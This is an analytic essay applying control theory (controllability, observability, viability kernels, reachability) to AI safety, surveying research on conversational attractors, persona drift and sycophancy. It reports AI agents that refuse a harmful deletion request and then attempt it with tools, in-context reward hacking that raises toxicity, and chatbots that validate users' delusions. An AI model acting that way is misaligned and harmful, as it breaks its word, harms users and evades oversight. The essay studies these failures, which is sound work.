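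In the append loop, about 40 tokens of text that resembled a natural continuation were enough to make half of the runs end in a different cluster from their untouched twins. The share levelled off near 67%, so the push itself accounted for at most about 32 percentage points. Lasting change was rarer and depended on how much of the conversation the loop retained:

| Outcome at the last step | Loop keeps the latest 12,000 characters | Loop keeps everything |
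|---|---|---|
| The push moved the run, and it is still outside its original cluster | 36% with 400 tokens | About 50% with 400 tokens, 75–80% with 1,500 |
| The push moved the run, and it is still in the cluster it moved to | About 16% with any amount up to 400 tokens | About 50% with 1,500 tokens |

With limited memory, the inserted text dropped out of the context within 10 to 15 steps. Kaplanski points out that a loop that soon loses harmful text will also lose a correction, so an operator may have to repeat the correction for as long as the problem lasts.

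In the replace loop, almost every run appeared to switch, mainly because the inserted text became the entire next state. When the model could read the text but its own output still became the next state, only 12–32% of runs switched. In a dialogue loop between a curious user and a helpful agent, five tokens of unrelated text led to switching in 62% of runs. The same kind of text had no effect above chance in the append loop.

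These results show that any claim about attractors needs to specify the update rule. They provide little evidence about safety, because Kaplanski did not grade the content of the clusters, and a run that moved from one harmless topic to another counted as a switch.

### Conversations between models

Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When both speakers were copies of the same model, conversations that began in a similar region of the embedding space ended in regions specific to each model. For every model, the distance between its endpoints and those of the nearest other model was larger than the spread of its own endpoints. The pattern remained when the researchers removed the debating roles and when they repeated some runs with different random seeds.

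When two different models debated, one often shifted towards the other's manner. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, which began to comment on the conversation itself as Haiku did, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. A safety test of one model alone could therefore miss behaviour that the model picks up from a partner. But separate endpoints are not enough to show that each region is an attractor, because differences in the models' writing styles would separate the texts even if nothing drew a displaced conversation back.

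In Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4, which Ko and Geiping cite, over 90% of conversations between two copies of the model moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to messages made largely of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy replies in a slightly more positive tone than the other used. The conversations converge in the way that interests Ellen, though their endpoint is more strange than dangerous.

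### When the loop passes through actions

Feedback can also push a model towards harm when its goal is incomplete. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "in-context reward hacking" for cases where a model uses feedback to pursue a goal while it is running and causes harmful side effects. In the paper's simulation, an agent wrote Twitter posts to increase engagement, and it could read its earlier posts and improve on them. Both engagement and toxicity rose over the rounds. Tests of single replies would miss this trend, because it appears only once the model can respond to its own results.

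An agent's actions can also contradict what it says. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, gave seven models tools to read files, write files and run code, with up to ten turns per task. One request was to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Four models refused in words and then used the tools anyway. In the example the researchers describe in detail, the agent called the request unethical and illegal, read the database several times and then tried to delete the record. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 refused and took no action, while Mistral 7B neither refused nor acted.

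Yu and colleagues call this safety drift and attribute it to the design of the loop. The refusal was only text, so the program kept prompting the model for its next action while the request was still unmet. Ending the task at the refusal would have prevented the attempt without any change to the model. But the evidence is thin. Each model tried this task only once under the main protocol, all seven models are old by the standards of 2026, and the score counts any tool use as a failure, even opening the file. The score also compares words with actions over a whole episode and does not measure how behaviour changes from turn to turn.

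The same study found a trap that did no harm beyond wasting computation. Llama 3.1 had to calculate an average profit, but it kept repeating the same tool call instead of finishing. Each call led to the same call again, much as a fixed point maps to itself.

Feedback can also occur among many agents. Suppose a thousand agents work on similar tasks and can all read the same message board, and several hundred of them end up taking the same harmful action.

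Agents read each other's output on the board, so the action can spread from one agent to another. A model that treats the agents separately would leave out the part of the state that connects them. We can't tell from the total alone how much the board contributed, because similar agents with similar tasks might make the same choice independently. Comparing how often agents took the action before and after they read other agents' messages could separate the two explanations.

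### Chatbots that reinforce false beliefs

A loop can also run through a user's beliefs. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users and validate what they say. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, ask whether it could mislead even a user who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Their formal model concerns one claim, such as whether vaccines are safe, and assumes that she is initially undecided. Each round has four steps:

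1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random according to her current belief. If she is 60% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth with probability 60%.
3. With probability π, the chatbot reports whatever best supports her opinion, and invents it if necessary. Otherwise it reports one of the two pieces at random and truthfully.
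4. The user updates her belief as if the report were impartial.

Each report shifts her odds by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, toward the claim it supports. One misleading report moves her from 50% to 60% confidence in the falsehood. Once misleading reports outnumber accurate ones by twelve, she is over 99% confident, which the paper counts as a catastrophic delusional spiral.

If her confidence in the falsehood is p, the next report misleads her with probability πp + 0.4(1 − π). When this exceeds one half, her belief tends to move further from the truth. With π = 0.6, that happens once p is above about 57%. An undecided user starts just below this threshold, and a single misleading report takes her across it. Certainty in the truth and certainty in the falsehood are then both attractors, and which one she approaches depends on chance. If π is below one sixth, the probability stays under one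 half for every p, so false certainty is no longer an attractor. She may still reach it by chance, but later reports will tend to bring her back. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements by Fanous and colleagues (2025) that put π between 50% and 70% for leading models.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven levels of chatbot sycophancy (π). Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot and occurred in half of the conversations at π = 1, where the chatbot reinforces whichever opinion the user states first. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals than a sycophantic one at every level of π above zero. Some of the harm therefore comes from the feedback between user and chatbot, not just from the false information.

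Making the chatbot truthful helps only partly, because it can still choose which truth to report. At least one of the two pieces of evidence points to the falsehood with probability 1 − 0.6², or 64%, so a chatbot that is always sycophantic can give a fully convinced user true but misleading evidence in that share of rounds. The boundary moves from 50% to about 71%, which makes false certainty harder to reach but leaves it an attractor. Warning the user that the chatbot may be sycophantic also reduces the number of spirals but does not eliminate them.

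The model shows that even a rational user can spiral. It cannot be used to estimate how many real users are at risk, partly because the user in the model learns about the claim only from the chatbot. Reports from friends, doctors or newspapers would not depend on her opinion, so they could reduce her error, as residents' reports did in the policing loop.

Experiments with real models and simulated users are closer to practice. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in which a simulated user became convinced that they had found a new theory of AI sentience. Qwen 3 32B was cautious at first, but after the user pressed it for several turns and mentioned that relatives were worried, it said the user was not losing touch with reality.

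The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases of delusional spiraling, according to Chandra and colleagues, who also cite press reports linking serious cases to at least 14 deaths. Two of the users they describe came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that 37.5% of the chatbot messages in the logs it studied ascribed grand significance to the user. This fits the proposed mechanism, but to show that such flattery caused the users' beliefs, researchers would need to know how common it is in conversations that end well and what the users believed beforehand.

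### Whether unsafe personas are attractors

Cleo Nardo's essay *The Waluigi Effect* (2023) conjectures more generally that unsafe personas are attractors, so a model will eventually fall into one if the conversation is long enough. The argument assumes that a model continues a text as some character would. Well-behaved text could come from a good character or from a bad one who is pretending, so the bad character remains possible however long the good behaviour lasts, but one openly bad act rules out the good character.

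The conjecture depends on whether the model can leave an unsafe persona after entering one. Suppose the model has a 1% chance per turn of entering such a persona. If it never leaves, 63% of conversations will have entered one within 100 turns, and almost all within 500. If it has a 20% chance per turn of leaving, it will spend only about 5% of its time there in the long run. The model could still do serious harm during that time, but the conversation would not be converging on an unsafe state.

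To test the conjecture, researchers would have to define an unsafe persona by the model's behaviour, such as how often it fulfils harmful requests, and then estimate both chances. They would need to keep the user's messages comparable before and after the change, because a user who keeps pressing for bad behaviour can make a passing response look like a lasting persona. They would also need many different starting conversations, since few of them would reach an attractor with a small basin.

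Lu and colleagues come closest to such a test. They recorded the internal activity of three open models in their default assistant role and while playing other characters, and used the average difference between the two as a scale. They then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with other models playing the users. The models stayed near the assistant end of the scale in conversations about coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. In a separate test, models further from the assistant end gave more harmful answers on the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. However, distance alone does not make a persona unsafe. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

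The latest message was the main influence on the models. Its content explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the scale, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. A persona with a strong pull would keep replies near the same point on the scale even when the messages changed. The effects of the message and the persona can't be fully separated, because each message also depends on the conversation before it.

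The models could also return to the assistant range. In one conversation, Qwen began in an unethical role, and ordinary how-to questions gradually brought it back. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. This contradicts the claim that one bad act determines a model's later behaviour. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* also cites Yan and colleagues (2024), who found that models in long conversations stop following the constraints users have set and revert to their default behaviour. If the default is a safe assistant, this drift leads towards safety.

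On this evidence, the conjecture looks wrong as a claim about all long conversations. A narrower version is more plausible. On this view, a user who keeps pushing in one direction and a model that keeps agreeing hold each other in a harmful state. Qwen's conversation about AI sentience fits this description, as does Chandra and colleagues' model. The agents that refused and then acted give the general conjecture some support, but ten turns are too few to show whether they would have stopped again.

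Short experiments could miss an unsafe persona that a model rarely enters but never leaves. If the chance of entering it is 1% per turn, only 14% of conversations would have entered it within 15 turns. The chance of leaving is easier to measure, because researchers can start conversations in the unsafe persona, continue them with ordinary messages and count how many turns the model takes to leave it.

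## Reachability and controllability

A correction can change where a loop settles only if it affects the part of the state that causes the unsafe behavior. When a system's equations are known, control theory can often determine whether any input affects that part. The basic concept is the reachable set, which contains every state that some sequence of control inputs can produce from a given starting state.

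In the earlier example, x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t), with u between −1 and 1 and no disturbance. From 0, the controller can bring x anywhere between −1 and 1 in one step, between −2.2 and 2.2 in two, and past 10 in seven. From 6, it can bring x only to values between 6.2 and 8.2 in one step, and it can never return x to 0. The reachable set therefore depends on the starting state, the time allowed and the strength of the input.

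A system is controllable if the controller can steer it from any state to any other in finite time. Gilbert (1963) credits this definition to Rudolf Kalman, but Kalman's *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960) requires only that the controller can bring every state to zero. A system that resets its state to zero at every step, whatever the input, meets the second definition but not the first, because it can't reach any nonzero state. Kalman excluded such cases by assuming that, without input, the current state always determines the previous one.

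Neither definition restricts the states the system passes through on the way to the target state, or requires that the system be able to stay there.

### Kalman's test

For a system with n variables, the linear form of the state equation is

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t).

Here x is a list of n numbers. The matrix A, a table of numbers, describes how each variable affects the next value of every variable, and B describes how the input affects each one. The test assumes that there is no disturbance and that inputs can be as large as the controller likes. It uses the matrix

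[B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B].

The system is controllable exactly when this matrix has rank n, meaning that it has n linearly independent columns. Columns are linearly independent when none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

*Mathematical Control Theory* (Sontag, 1998) proves this by following the system from zero. After one step the state is B·u(0). During the next step A acts on that state and the controller adds another input, so the state becomes AB·u(0) + B·u(1). After three steps it is A²B·u(0) + AB·u(1) + B·u(2). Each column is the effect of one input after a certain delay, and the controller can only choose how much of each to use. If the columns cover n independent directions, every state is some combination of them. The same holds from any other starting state, because the controller only has to produce the difference between the target and the state the system would have reached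 without input.

The list can stop at Aⁿ⁻¹B because once a step adds no new direction, no later step does either, and the state space has only n independent directions. So if a controller cannot steer a three-variable system from zero to some target in three steps, it cannot do so in more steps.

### Three examples with two variables

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are departures from normal, neither affects the other, and there is a single input. As before, a departure of 10 in either direction is unsafe.

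| Growth factors of x₁ and x₂ | Variables the input touches | B | AB | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 0.5 | x₂ only | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | 1 |
| 0.5 and 1.2 | x₂ only | (0, 1) | (0, 1.2) | 1 |
| 1.2 and 0.5 | Both | (1, 1) | (1.2, 0.5) | 2 |

If x₁ is multiplied by 1.2 at each step and the input affects only x₂, the controller can set x₂ to any value but cannot stop x₁ from growing. Any initial departure in x₁ eventually passes 10.

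With the factors swapped, the rank is still 1 and the system is still non-controllable. For example, the controller cannot hold x₁ at 3. But x₁ now halves at every step on its own, going from 8 to 4, 2 and 1. The growing variable is now x₂, which the input affects, and the rule u = −0.7·x₂ reduces its factor from 1.2 to 0.5. Both departures then shrink towards zero. Engineers call such a system stabilisable, meaning that some choice of inputs stops every growing part of the motion, even if some states remain out of reach.

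When the input acts on both variables, the rank is 2 and the controller can bring any state to zero in two steps. From (1, 1), an input of −1.7 leads to (−0.5, −1.2), and an input of 0.6 then leads to (0, 0). Each input adds the same amount to both variables, but its effects on them differ a step later because the variables grow at different rates.

A non-controllable system can therefore still be safe. Sontag shows that the variables of any non-controllable linear system can be redefined so that the state splits into two parts, one that the input can steer fully and one that "cannot be controlled in any way". The system is stabilisable if the uncontrollable part decays to zero by itself. To support Ellen's claim, a proof that AI is non-controllable in this sense would also have to show that the uncontrollable part grows, and that its growth leads to conditions lethal to humans.

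A controller can steer a variable indirectly, through another variable that it acts on. If a tenth of x₂ were added to x₁ at each step in the first example, AB would become (0.1, 0.5) and the rank would rise to 2. The controller could then use x₂ to steer x₁. Sontag's example is a pendulum balanced upright on a motorised cart. The only input is the force that drives the cart, but near the upright position it controls the cart's position and speed as well as the pendulum's angle and rate of fall.

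An input that affects every variable may still not be enough to control the system. Suppose an operator can only send the same correction to two copies of an AI agent. Without correction, each copy's departure from normal is multiplied by 1.2 at every step, and the departures start at 1 and −1. Any correction that brings one copy closer to normal pushes the other further away, and the difference between them grows by 20% per step whatever the operator does. Here B is (1, 1) and AB is (1.2, 1.2), so the matrix [B AB] has rank 1, but full control of two variables requires rank 2. Kalman described the same problem for two identical devices connected in parallel.

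### Controllable systems that still fail

The rank test uses only A and B, so it does not reflect limits on the input. Suppose that in the third example u must stay between −1 and 1. The rank is still 2. But if x₁ starts at 6, its next value would be 7.2 without input and 6.2 with the strongest correction. After nine steps at full strength, x₁ has passed 10.

The boundary is at 5, where one step adds exactly as much as the strongest input can remove. Beyond it, the system will eventually fail whatever the controller does, even if it is still well inside the safe range. If the controller were twice as strong, it could recover from any departure below 10. Kalman's 1960 paper states the general version as a well-known fact, that when inputs are bounded, the growing part of a controllable system can be brought back to zero only from within a bounded region. The next section covers the states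 from which a controller can avoid harm forever.

Even unlimited inputs do not guarantee safety. If the two copies of the agent differ slightly, with factors of 1.2 and 1.19, the rank becomes 2, and the operator can bring both departures to zero in two steps, using inputs of about −286 and 341. But the first input moves both departures to about −285, far inside the unsafe set.

A slower correction would not avoid this. The gap between the copies starts at 2 and grows by 19.5% per step, apart from a small amount that depends on the sum of the two departures. While both departures are below 10 in size, that amount is less than 0.1 and the growth is at least 0.39, so the gap widens at every step until one of the copies becomes unsafe. No input of any size can prevent harm from this start, even though the system is controllable in the textbook sense.

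Sontag shows that almost all linear systems pass the test. If a system fails, a tiny random change to the numbers in A and B will nearly always make it pass. Engineers who estimate those numbers from measurements will therefore almost certainly find that the system is controllable, even if it is not. In the first example, a measurement error might make the input's effect on x₁ appear to be 0.001 instead of 0. The rank would then be 2, but holding x₁ at 1 would take an input of −200 at every step. Sontag therefore recommends estimating how close a system is to failing the test. One can measure this by the smallest change to A and B that would make the system fail.

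This also affects claims that a system is uncontrollable. A system fails the test only if some quantity is exactly zero or some quantities coincide exactly. There may be good reasons to expect this, such as the input having no connection to a variable. Otherwise, it is more useful to ask how large an input would be needed and whether anyone could supply it.

### What the controller measures

Controllers usually measure only an output, a quantity that depends on the state, such as a temperature or a test score. A system is output controllable if the controller can steer the output to any value. Brcic and Yampolskiy write that people who want control usually aim for this, but an output-controllable system can still become unsafe. In the first example, if x₂ is the only output, the controller can steer it to any value while x₁ grows without limit. Similarly, a developer might be able to raise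 a model's score on a fixed set of safety questions as high as desired while its behaviour elsewhere gets worse.

Output controllability may also be more useful than control of the whole state, provided the output includes the variables that can cause harm, because the others don't need to be steered.

A system is observable if the controller can work out its state from a record of outputs and inputs. Suppose an instrument shows only the sum x₁ + x₂, with growth factors of 1.2 and 0.5 and no input. If it reads 3 and then 2.9, we have x₁ + x₂ = 3 and 1.2·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ = 2.9, so x₁ started at 2 and x₂ at 1. If the growth factors were equal, later readings would add no information to the first, and the controller could not separate the variables. If the instrument showed only x₂, x₁ could take any value without changing the readings.

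The test for observability has the same form as the test for controllability. If C is the row of numbers that turns the state into the output, then the n rows C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ must be linearly independent. Each system has a dual, in which inputs and outputs swap roles, and a system is controllable exactly when its dual is observable. Kalman called this relation duality.

Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude from duality that state controllability is impossible without observability. This is a mistake, because duality connects the controllability of one system to the observability of another. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, states that controllability does not depend on how the outputs are formed. In the third example, removing every instrument would leave the rank at 2. The right inputs would still exist, but the controller could calculate them only if it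 knew the starting state exactly, and any unseen disturbance to x₁ would then grow by a fifth per step. Brcic and Yampolskiy are therefore right that practical control of growing variables depends on measurement, but the theorem they cite does not show it.

Kalman proved that any linear system can be divided into four parts, according to whether the input touches them and whether the output shows them. Friedland, in *Controllability and Observability*, gives an example with one variable of each kind. The consequences are most serious when the variable is growing:

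| A growing variable | The output shows it | The output does not show it |
|---|---|---|
| The input touches it | The controller can see the growth and stop it, if the input is strong enough | Some input would stop the growth, but the controller does not know which or when |
| The input does not touch it | The controller gets a warning but can do nothing with this input | The controller gets no warning and could do nothing with one |

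The worst case is a growing variable that inputs cannot affect and outputs do not reflect, because testing will not reveal it. Kalman showed that applying inputs and recording outputs can identify only the part of a system that is both affected by the inputs and reflected in the outputs. Engineers could therefore build a model that predicts every test result but omits the variable that eventually causes the failure.

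If an unstable part of a system does not affect the output, that alone makes it dangerous. Kalman describes an analogue computer, which represents numbers by physical quantities such as voltages, with an unstable part of this kind. Electrical noise disturbs that part, and the disturbance grows unnoticed until the machine exceeds its normal range and stops working. In another of his examples, the growing part cancels out when an engineer simplifies the formula relating input to output, so anyone relying on the formula would think the system was stable.

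All these properties depend on which inputs and instruments are available. A new instrument can make a hidden variable visible. For example, Lu and colleagues recorded the internal activity of language models, which gave them information that the models' replies did not. A new input can likewise affect a variable that earlier inputs left untouched. Ellen would therefore have to show that every possible B, not just every existing one, leaves something untouched.

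### Nonlinear systems

A and B are the same in every state of a linear system, but in most real systems the effect of an input depends on the current state. Sontag writes that controllability is "far more difficult to characterize" in such systems.

Parking a car shows one reason. The car's state consists of its position, given by two numbers, and the direction it points. Suppose for simplicity that the car can only drive straight or turn on the spot, so no input moves it sideways. A driver goes forward 1 metre, turns 10° to the left, reverses 1 metre and turns 10° back to the right. The car now points the same way as before, but it is about 17 centimetres to the right of where it started because it reversed along a slightly different line from the one it drove forward on. Real cars cannot turn on the spot, but drivers use the same effect to get into a parking space.

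A Lie bracket expresses this leftover movement mathematically. It takes two motions and gives the direction in which the system shifts when someone performs both briefly and then undoes them in the same order. Hermann and Krener (1977), in *Nonlinear Controllability and Observability*, use brackets to extend Kalman's test. They collect the directions in which the inputs can move the system, the brackets of those motions, the brackets of those brackets, and so on. If the collection includes n independent directions at a state, the system passes the test at that state. For the car, driving and turning supply two directions, and their bracket supplies the third. For a linear system, the brackets produce the columns of AB, A²B and so on, and the condition reduces to Kalman's.

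A linear approximation of the parked car fails Kalman's test because, to first order, neither input moves the car sideways. The approximation omits the Lie bracket, which describes the sideways motion produced by alternating the inputs. A real system may therefore be controllable even if its linear model fails the test.

Passing the nonlinear test also establishes less than passing the linear one. It establishes local accessibility, which means that the controller can reach a solid region of states near the starting state, not just a line or a surface. But the starting state may lie on the edge of that region. Suppose a current carries a boat downstream, and the crew can only steer it from side to side. The drift and the steering are independent directions, so the boat passes the test and can reach a whole region of the river, but all of that region is downstream. If a waterfall spans the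 river ahead, the crew cannot avoid going over it, although they can choose where.

Hermann and Krener call the property "weak" controllability because it also counts movement backwards along the system's possible paths. The boat therefore counts as connected to points upstream that it could have drifted from, even though it can never return to them. This distinction disappears for linear systems with unlimited inputs. Failing the nonlinear test is more informative, because Hermann and Krener prove that a system described by analytic functions, such as polynomials, sines and exponentials, cannot be controllable if it fails the test at any state.

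Local results also do not determine what happens over longer distances. Hermann and Krener point out that even a controllable system may have to travel a long way to reach a nearby state. For example, a driver who has just passed a house on a one-way street has to go round the block to get back to it. In a dangerous system, the only route might pass through the unsafe set.

A correction that works near one state may also fail at another. Take the rule x(t+1) = x(t)² + u(t), with u between −0.1 and 0.1. Near 0, the controller can move x in either direction and hold it at any point within a small range. From 1.2, even the strongest downward correction at every step takes x to 1.34, 1.70, 2.78 and on without bound. A developer who shows that small corrections work on today's AI system has tested only one region of the state space. Hermann and Krener note that local controllability at every state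 would make the whole system controllable, but a handful of tests cannot establish local controllability at every state.

Applying these results to AI is difficult because they all start from explicit equations. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about control engineering in general and argues that its methods do not transfer directly to systems that have learned their behaviour from data. Computing the brackets requires a formula for how every input changes the state. Developers can write down that formula for a neural network, even one with billions of parameters, but nobody has one for the people and institutions that respond to the network. Researchers therefore mostly estimate by experiment how far inputs can steer a language model.

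## States from which failure can no longer be avoided

Keeping a system safe requires less than controllability. At each step, the controller only needs an input that keeps the state out of the unsafe set and leaves another such input available at the next step. In the earlier example, x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t), where u lies between −1 and 1 and harm begins when x reaches 10 or −10. From x = 5, no sequence of inputs can bring x back to 0, but an input of −1 at every step holds it at 5 forever.

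Jean-Pierre Aubin and his collaborators developed viability theory to study this requirement. *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) defines the theory's main concept, the viability kernel, as the set of states from which some choice of inputs keeps the system within a desirable set forever. For safety, the desirable set is everything outside the unsafe set. Some safe states may lie outside the kernel, and from these no choice of inputs can stop the system from eventually entering the unsafe set.

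The earlier car that could no longer stop before a traffic jam was in such a state. If its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second, a gap of 40 metres is too short at 30 metres per second but long enough at 20, so whether the car is in the kernel depends on both its speed and its distance from the jam. The kernel also depends on the available inputs as well as the unsafe set, and would be larger if the driver could swerve into an empty lane.

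### Finding the kernel by deletion

A simple procedure finds the kernel:

1. List all states outside the unsafe set.
2. Delete every state from which no permitted input leads to a state still on the list.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round deletes nothing.

Every remaining state has an input that leads to another remaining state, so the controller can keep the system in these states forever. Rungger and Tabuada (2016), in *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems*, credit the procedure to Bertsekas. *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (2026) shows that the procedure must end if there are finitely many states, because every round except the last deletes at least one.

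In the small example, the strongest correction takes a departure x to 1.2x − 1. This is below 10 only if x is below 11/1.2, or 9.17, so the first round removes every departure of 9.17 or more. The second round requires the next state to be below 9.17, which lowers the bound to 8.47. Each round adds 1 to the bound and divides the result by 1.2, which shrinks the bound's distance to 5 by a sixth. The bound approaches 5 but never reaches it, so the kernel is all departures of at most 5.

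After k rounds, the list holds the states from which the controller can avoid harm for at least k steps. The departure of 6 in the previous section, which passed 10 after nine steps of full correction, therefore stays on the list for eight rounds and is removed in the ninth. Failure would occur at step 22 from a departure of 5.1, and at step 47 from 5.001. Because failure takes longest from states just outside the kernel, a long period without harm is weak evidence that a system is still inside it.

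Stopping the calculation early also gives a misleading answer because, as Rungger and Tabuada point out, the intermediate lists are not generally safe sets. For example, 8.4 is still on the list after two rounds, but the best next state the controller can reach from there is 9.08, which is not on the list. Without disturbances, one can avoid this by working outwards from zero. The list starts with only 0, and each round adds the safe states from which some input leads to a state already on the list.

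| Rounds | Bound when deleting from the safe states | Bound when adding to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 9.17 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 8.47 | 1.53 |
| 5 | 7.01 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 5.81 | 4.19 |
| 20 | 5.13 | 4.87 |

The last column leaves out some safe states but never includes a doomed one, so the calculation can stop after any round. Rungger and Tabuada propose another remedy that also works with disturbances. They delete states as if the disturbance were slightly larger than it is. With an assumed disturbance of 0.1, their stopping rule ends the calculation after 14 rounds at a bound of 4.93. The resulting set is safe because full correction takes 4.93 to 4.92.

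For more complicated systems, engineers usually divide the state space into a grid, but the computation required rises steeply with the number of variables. A kernel computed on a grid may also include unsafe states, according to *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025).

The kernel also determines how much freedom the controller has, because any input is acceptable if it leaves the next state inside the kernel. At 5, only −1 is acceptable. At 4, anything from −1 to 0.2 is acceptable, and below 3.33 every permitted input is. A safe controller can therefore leave a system alone most of the time and intervene only near the kernel's boundary.

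A system that starts inside its kernel can still fail if its controller is poor, so an observed failure does not show that the system started outside it. In the small example, a controller that never used more than half its strength would fail from any departure above 2.5, although full strength would have been enough up to 5. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) makes a related distinction for systems steered by neural networks, between states from which some permitted input would lead to a given target and states from which the network's own choice leads there. Similarly, if an AI system reaches a harmful state under today's safeguards, those safeguards have failed, but better ones might have worked from the same start.

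### Worst-case disturbances

With a disturbance w, the controller must choose u before it learns w, so an input is safe only if the next state stays on the list for every allowed w. If w can be anything from −0.4 to 0.4, a departure of x becomes at worst 1.2x − 0.6 under full correction. The deletion procedure then gives bounds of 10, 8.83, 7.86, 7.05 and so on, approaching 3.

For a disturbance of size d, the same calculation gives a bound of 5(1 − d). No safe states remain once d exceeds 1/1.2, or about 0.83, even though the bound stays positive until d reaches 1, where the disturbance is as strong as the controller. At d = 0.9, for example, the bound is 0.5, and a single disturbance can move the system further than that. Starting from 0, the first disturbance moves x to 0.9, which grows to 1.08 before the next correction takes effect. Full correction reduces x to 0.08, and the next disturbance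 raises it to 0.98. It grows at every later step and passes 10 at step 19.

No other starting state lets the system last longer under the worst disturbances. A similar result holds for systems in continuous time without disturbances. *The method of characteristics revisited. A viability approach* shows that if a closed and bounded set has an empty viability kernel, there is a finite limit on how long any trajectory can stay in it.

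Failing against the worst disturbances is different from failing against all of them. At d = 0.4, a departure of 4 passes 10 at step 11 in the worst case. With no disturbances, the controller brings it back to 0 in nine steps. The most helpful disturbances would push inwards by 0.4 every time, which would save any departure up to 7:

| Departure when the disturbance is at most 0.4 | Worst disturbances | Most helpful disturbances |
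|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | Controller can prevent harm for ever | Controller can prevent harm for ever |
| Above 3, up to 7 | Harm is unavoidable | Controller can prevent harm for ever |
| Above 7, below 10 | Harm is unavoidable | Harm is unavoidable |

If the system starts above 3, nobody can guarantee safety. But Ellen would need a start above 7, or evidence about which disturbances will occur, to show that the system will converge on unsafe states.

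Control theorists often describe the worst case as a game between two players. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), one player chooses the control input and tries to keep the system out of a target set, while the other chooses the disturbance and tries to drive it there. In the paper's example, the system is two aircraft, and the target set contains all positions in which they are less than five miles apart. The backward reachable set contains the states from which the second player can bring the aircraft that close at a given time, whatever the first player does. Because getting too close is unsafe at any time, engineers usually compute the backward reachable tube, which contains the states from which the second player can force this at any moment up to the given time.

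The second player, which represents the disturbance, may take the controller's current input into account, because a guarantee has to cover the worst possible disturbance for whatever input the controller picks. The rule does not imply that a real disturbance, such as wind, reacts to the pilot.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability solves this game in continuous time. It starts from a function g that is negative or zero in the target set and positive outside it, such as the distance to the set's edge. G(x, t) is the final value of g that the controller can guarantee from state x at time t. If f is the rate at which the state changes, G satisfies

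∂G/∂t + max over u of min over w of [∇G · f(x, u, w)] = 0,

and equals g at the final time. Here ∇G is the gradient, which shows how G changes with each state variable. The bracket is therefore the rate at which movement of the state raises or lowers G. The controller chooses u to make this rate as large as possible, and the disturbance then makes it as small as possible. Where G is zero or negative, the controller cannot keep the system out of the target set at the final time.

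The small example works in steps, but we can measure its margin the same way, as the distance to 10. From a departure of 6 with no disturbance, the best margin is 0.70 after eight steps and −0.16 after nine. A negative margin means the system fails, and the margin's size shows by how much it fails or avoids failure.

In a continuous version, x changes at a rate of 0.2x + u + w. The controller can stop x from moving further from zero as long as 0.2|x| is at most 1 − d, so at d = 0.9 it can keep x within 0.5 of zero forever. The stepwise version had no safe states at the same d, because each disturbance had a whole step to grow before the controller could respond. Delay can therefore shrink the kernel or remove it.

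The tube grows with the time horizon, because a longer horizon gives the disturbance more chances to force a failure. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019) describes how the calculation can converge to a tube that covers all future time. The safe states outside that tube form the viability kernel of the game. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) calls this notion of safety conservative because it excludes states from which the system might still avoid failure, such as a departure of 4 in the table above. Bajcsy and Fisac propose the same kind of game for conversations between people and AI.

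### Risk over long periods

If the disturbances are random, one can ask how likely the system is to survive instead of whether the worst case would destroy it. Let p(t) be the chance of failure in year t, given that the system has survived until then. The chance of surviving T years is the product

(1 − p(1)) · (1 − p(2)) · … · (1 − p(T)).

If p(t) never falls below some fixed positive number c, this product is at most (1 − c) to the power T, which tends to zero as T grows. The system is then certain to fail eventually, however small c is. But if the yearly chances have a finite sum and none of them equals 1, the system may survive for ever. From some year onwards, the remaining chances add up to less than one half. The system has a positive chance of reaching that year, and if it does, it has a better than even chance of never failing.

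| Yearly chance of failure, given survival so far | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 1% in year 1, 1/2% in year 2, 1/3% in year 3 and so on | 95% | 93% | 0 |
| 1% in year 1, then half as much each year | 98% | 98% | 98% |

In the middle row, failure is eventually certain even though the risk falls towards zero, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. But the chance of survival would take about 10^30 years to fall to one half. We may therefore learn almost nothing about the next thousand years from an argument that failure is eventually certain.

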